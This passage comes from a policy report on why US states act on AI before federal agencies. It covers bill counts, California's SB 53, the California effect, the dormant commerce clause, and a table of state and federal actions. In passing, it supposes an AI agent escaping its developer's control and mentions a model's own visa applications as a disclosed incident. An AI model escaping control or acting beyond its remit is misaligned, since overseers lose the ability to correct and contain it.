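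AISI would gain less from such training than the state would. AISI might benefit more from seeing California's incident reports and risk summaries, but the state could share very little of them. Its emergency services office must restrict summaries of internal risks to staff with a specific need to know. The office can pass incident reports to other American authorities after considering trade secrets and security, but SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the recipients. New York lets its office share reports with other "governmental bodies", but it is unclear whether these include foreign ones.

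AISI would also have to be careful about what it sent to California. Its contracts with developers limit what it can share, and the state's public records law might require officials to release what they received. SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and developers' internal risk assessments from that law. It does not mention documents from a foreign testing institute, so AISI would need to be sure that another exemption applied.

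Enforcement creates a more serious conflict, because developers might share much less with AISI if its findings could reach a state attorney general, especially now that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI. AISI's work with CAISI does not carry the same risk, because CAISI cannot fine anyone. An agreement could bar AISI from sharing findings about particular companies, but a state would want those findings most.

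The federal government could also retaliate. Its September 2026 request to withhold models from AISI showed how quickly it could disrupt the institute's work. The Straits Times described the reported reversal in October as a sign of a "softer stance" on international AI safety efforts, but the administration could change its mind again. AISI has more to lose than California does, because it cannot do its main job without American models, while a state can get testing expertise from universities, non-profits and private auditors.

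A broad agreement with California would therefore not be worthwhile for AISI at present. AISI could instead offer public training in Inspect to officials from any state, including Republican ones, and work with state universities on open-weight models. Neither would require it to share a company's secrets, and both would be harder for Washington to portray as British support for one governor. States that want their own experts to examine unreleased models would still have to persuade developers to allow it, or pass laws that require it.

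## Why states and cities sometimes act before federal agencies

Most early state action on AI happened because Congress finds it hard to pass contested laws and states already have broad powers to make their own. Party control, the AI industry and the copying of existing laws help explain which states act and what they regulate.

### Counting the bills

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, of which 144 became law. In 2024, they introduced 634, of which 99 became law. For 2026, Niparko (2026), in *AI Regulation in 2026*, cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted.

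Trackers define an AI bill differently, so these figures do not show that the number of new laws nearly doubled in a year. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws in 2025. It counted 109 by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 that year, of which legislatures passed 20.

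Most of the new laws are modest. Of the 144 that MultiState counted for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 covered only the public sector's use of AI, and 27 imposed no duties. Only 28, including the frontier AI laws of California and New York, placed specific duties on private developers or deployers.

### Obstacles in Washington

A bill normally has to get through a committee and a vote in each chamber of Congress, win 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and get the president's signature. A bill with an 80% chance at each of five independent stages would have a 33% chance of becoming law. Congress has passed fewer and fewer laws since at least the 1980s, according to *Horizontal Federalism and the Problem of Extraterritoriality in Energy Policy* (Kolodny 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Institute for Law & AI adds that growing polarisation has made legislation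 harder to pass than ever.

Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures told a conference that the lack of movement in Congress was a key reason for state AI bills, PYMNTS reports. She compared AI with consumer privacy, where many states passed laws because there was no federal standard.

This explanation fits the frontier laws well. It also explains why they have survived, since Republican leaders who wanted to override them faced the same obstacles in Congress. It fits narrower subjects less well, because Congress can legislate on AI when both parties agree, as it did in 2025 with the Take It Down Act on nonconsensual intimate images.

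Federal agencies' lack of legal authority is a weaker explanation. It matters for frontier models, because no statute lets CAISI or any other agency license them. But California acted on driverless cars even though the federal road safety agency can oversee their recalls, and Utah acted on medical software even though the FDA regulates it. They could do so because states decide who may drive and who may prescribe. In Waymo's case, the federal recall process had already led to a software update, and California stepped in when the update did not fully work.

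### Powers that states already have

States have often acted first on new technologies under their general power to protect health, safety and welfare, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out.

States can act even faster when they use laws they already have. California's attorney general sued OpenAI under existing law less than four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission also enforces a general law against deception, so legal power alone does not explain why this case came from a state. California's elected attorney general has different political incentives from a commission led by President Trump's appointees.

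Cities have less power, so New York City's hiring law reached local employers but not the software's developers.

All fifty states have these general powers, and only three have passed a broad frontier law. Something else must explain the difference.

### Which states act

One explanation is that in many states one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, which makes it easier to agree on a bill. Democrats controlled the state governments of California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier AI laws. But party control explains much less about AI laws in general. By July 2026, 69% of states under full Democratic control and 61% of those under full Republican control had passed an AI law that year, according to Brennen. In Minnesota, nearly every legislator voted for the ban on nudification tools, so it did not depend on one party outvoting the other.

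One-party control also does not guarantee a strong law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul insisted on rewriting the RAISE Act, although their own party had passed both bills. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) suggests that governors have often been more hesitant than legislators because they fear losing investment.

That fear should be greatest in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. But companies can't easily abandon a state with about 12% of the country's people and 14% of its economic output, and moving their headquarters would not free them from rules on selling to Californians. Having the companies nearby gave California more reason to go first, but states can regulate AI without that, as Illinois did when it passed the strictest audit requirement despite having no comparable AI industry. Utah, a much smaller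 state, made itself attractive to companies by relaxing its rules.

Ideas spread quickly after the first state acts, partly because states copy each other. In 2025 California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. By July 2026 another 14 states had passed such laws or similar ones, and eight of those states were under full Republican control. Brennen found that most of the later laws built on the first two, though Republican bills were more likely to include strong age checks.

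A model law does not spread if other states dislike it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act grew out of a working group of legislators from several states, but no other state passed a comparable law, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas greatly narrowed its own bill. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the frontier AI laws.

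### States as laboratories

In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice and let the state refuse one where existing businesses met the demand. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

This argument works only if states try different policies, someone measures the results, and other governments learn from them. Any harm must also stay mostly inside the state that runs the experiment.

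New York City's hiring law comes closest to this ideal because other governments can learn from its known faults. Colorado's first AI Act never took effect, so they can't learn from it in the same way.

California's SB 53 is a more ambitious experiment, and Ziosi and colleagues argue that it can inform federal policy. But New York and Illinois copied the law before California had published any summary of incident reports, so they adopted its design without knowing its results. The Great American AI Act was also drafted without those results. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adopts many of the states' safety provisions but changes the definition of a critical safety incident and the penalties. States had shown Congress that such a law could pass and that companies could operate under it, but not yet that it reduced risk.

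Critics also doubt that the effects of state experiments stay within the state. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) quotes the technology lawyer Neil Chilson, who says of the comparison between states and laboratories, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment."

### The California effect

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described how one state's rule can spread. He called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car pollution. A carmaker must meet California's standard to sell cars there. Once it has paid to redesign its engines, selling the same cars everywhere may be cheaper. The carmaker may also want other states to adopt the standard so that its competitors bear the same cost.

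Car emissions rules show both routes. Many manufacturers build their whole fleet to California's standard, and 17 other states have adopted its low-emission vehicle rules, according to Kolodny. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that carmakers opposed California's limits in the early 1960s, then argued that the state was a special case. The carmakers asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and others began to consider their own rules. Congress overrode state standards in 1967, with an exception for California.

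A rule is most likely to spread in this way if the state's market is too large for companies to leave, the state can enforce the rule, and companies cannot escape it by moving. The rule must also be stricter than those elsewhere, and making a separate version of a product for one state must cost more than following the strict rule everywhere.

Frontier models clearly meet the condition on market size. California's ability to enforce its rules is less certain because it has few people who can judge technical evidence. Whether a company can comply in only one state depends on what the rule requires.

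| Duty on a developer | Could it comply in one state only? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No, because anyone can read it online | People everywhere can use the information |
| Report incidents to officials | Yes | Small, unless officials share the reports |
| Train a model differently | Only by training or modifying a separate version | Large, because most developers would change the model for everyone |
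| Withhold a model or feature | Often, by checking where customers are | Small if the checks work |

Even the last kind of duty can, in practice, affect people it does not target. In June 2026, a federal ban on foreign users also cut off Americans because Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which spreads easily and places little burden on other states. But California's effect is hard to measure because leading developers already published safety frameworks.

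The companies' lobbying is better evidence of a California effect. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but in July 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged other states to follow California, New York and Illinois. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), he calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they form a national standard in practice. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) describes reverse federalism as a way round Congress's inability to pass technology laws, and reports that OpenAI had influenced the California and New York laws.

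Lehane also warns states against adding further requirements. A company can therefore encourage states to copy California's rule partly to keep the common standard at a level it already accepts. This is a weaker form of Vogel's effect, because it spreads California's rule but discourages other states from going further.

### The limit on burdening other states

Congress has power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not interfere too heavily with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause.

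The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a failed challenge to California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs. The ban applied equally to farmers inside and outside California, so the producers did not claim that it discriminated against other states. They made two other arguments.

They first asked for an almost automatic rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states. The Court unanimously refused. It worried that such a rule would cast doubt on many long-accepted state laws, since most of them affect people elsewhere in a national market, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant* explains.

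The producers then relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case. Under its test, a court can strike down a law that treats everyone equally if the burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others thought judges were not equipped to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral concerns. Six justices kept the test, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because only four justices held both views.

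Lawyers read the result differently. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Big Business Loses Dormant Commerce Clause as Tool Against States* stresses that the core of the doctrine is the ban on discrimination. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with money in AI companies, argues that the doctrine is "far from dormant" and could defeat some state AI bills. Both readings are defensible, since six justices kept the balancing test but the challengers lost under it.

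SB 53 would probably survive such a challenge. It treats developers from every state alike, and a court would be unlikely to find its paperwork burden clearly excessive compared with the value of learning about catastrophic risks.

A rule on training would be more vulnerable. If a state barred Larkspur, the invented developer, from training any model on detailed research about viruses, Larkspur would probably train one model without that research and sell it everywhere. A hospital in Ohio would then get a model that was worse at answering questions about disease. Frazier argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that this distinguishes AI from pork, because a farmer can build separate pens for the Californian market, but a second training run could cost a billion dollars.

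The difference is real but smaller than Frazier suggests. The pork producers also argued that one state's rule would force changes throughout a national supply chain, and they lost. Developers can change a model's behaviour after training, so if the state regulated dangerous answers instead of training data, Larkspur could filter answers for users in that state without changing the Ohio hospital's service.

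California's proposed shutdown power raises a similar problem. An order to stop offering a model to Californians would be easier to defend than an order to shut it down everywhere, but it would do much less to contain an agent that had escaped its developer's control.

Critics of state regulation are looking for other constitutional arguments. The Cato Institute (2026) proposes a test, based on Brandeis's 1925 opinion in *Buck v. Kuykendall*, of whether a state law obstructs the conditions for a functioning union. In that case, Brandeis rejected Washington State's attempt to keep a new bus line off an interstate route that the state considered well served. He was therefore willing to let a state limit competition in its own ice trade, but not in transport between states.

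### Should states wait?

The most serious objection to early state action is that it may burden people outside the state, who have no vote there. Kolodny, writing about energy, notes that voters in Iowa have little hope of changing a Californian law. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* applies the objection to AI, arguing that the ideal of states as laboratories fails when one or two large states effectively set the rules for everyone.

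But inaction can also harm people in other states. If a model built in San Francisco helped someone attack power stations, Iowans might lose electricity because California had required too little. Iowans also benefit from California's disclosure rules, because they can read the published frameworks without paying the officials who enforce the rules. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) adds that blocking state laws would leave people's state representatives powerless to protect them. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that make products worse or unavailable nationwide, and much weaker against disclosure rules.

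Critics also say that states know too little. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of rules for such a new technology. Lehane argues that states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have classified information. OpenAI has an interest in limiting what states may do, but Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar conclusion about extreme risks from general-purpose models. They think states are better placed to regulate AI in fields such as housing and insurance, where state officials already know the local market.

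A state can require disclosure without the expertise to test a model itself, but it would need that expertise to order an emergency shutdown safely.

States can also copy each other's mistakes, as they did with California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents a technology trade association's complaint that differences between states' definitions and duties make compliance expensive and the law uncertain. Copying reduces these problems but makes it more likely that every state's law has the same fault.

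Congress can correct a state's mistake if enough members agree. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and Congress overrode it less than a month after it took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that experts widely thought the food posed no additional risk and that about half the states were considering similar rules. Congress might act more slowly on frontier AI because its members still disagree about what should replace the state laws.

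### What the explanations miss

States were not the first governments to act on frontier models. President Biden's reporting order came more than two years before SB 53 took effect. AISI needed no statute to start work, and it was also testing models before any state had a law on frontier models.

The early state laws make more sense in light of later events. Trump cancelled Biden's order, leaving a gap that SB 53 partly filled. AISI's access also proved fragile in September 2026. A state statute takes longer to create, but a new president cannot cancel it and a company cannot opt out of it.

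Federal officials also moved quickly when they saw a threat to national security. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models without waiting for Congress to pass a frontier AI law. The White House issued its incident-reporting demand on the day Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications. The federal government is therefore slow mostly at making durable, public rules.

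Most states have not acted on frontier models. They may be content to rely on California's disclosures, fear losing investment, or expect Congress to override them. Federal pressure may also have deterred some states. Brennen found that 29 states had passed an AI law by July 2026, compared with 39 by July 2025. But states with more federal broadband money at stake were not clearly less likely to legislate, once he allowed for California's expected laws.

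| Case | Who acted | Legal power | How fast | Known effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | AISI | None; companies agree to take part | Joint test of an unreleased model within a year of its founding | Companies repaired weaknesses; access broke down in September 2026 |
| Hiring software | New York City | City law | Passed in 2021, enforced from July 2023 | Few published audits; some employers stopped using the tools |
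| Automated decisions | Colorado | State statute | Passed in 2024, replaced in 2026 | First law never took effect; new one starts in January 2027 |
| Frontier models | California | State statute | Signed one year after the 2024 veto | Legally binding frameworks; no known fines |
| Frontier models | New York and Illinois | State statutes | Signed in December 2025 and July 2026 | Most duties had not begun |
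| Hugging Face attack | California's attorney general | Older laws on nuisance and deception | Sued less than four months after disclosure | No ruling |
| Driverless cars | California's DMV | Permit conditions | Six days after the first November incident | Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides |
| AI prescribing | Utah | Agreement relaxing state rules | Trial began two years after the state created its AI office | Patients can get acne treatments; no published results |
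| Nudification tools | Minnesota | State statute | In force on 1 August 2026 | Appeals court suspended it on 2 October |
| Foreign access to models | US Commerce Department | Federal order | Took effect at once | Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide |
| Incident reporting | White House task force | No statute cited | Same day as Anthropic's disclosure | No stated penalties; compliance unknown |
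| National frontier law | Congress | Power over interstate commerce | No law passed | State laws remain in force |
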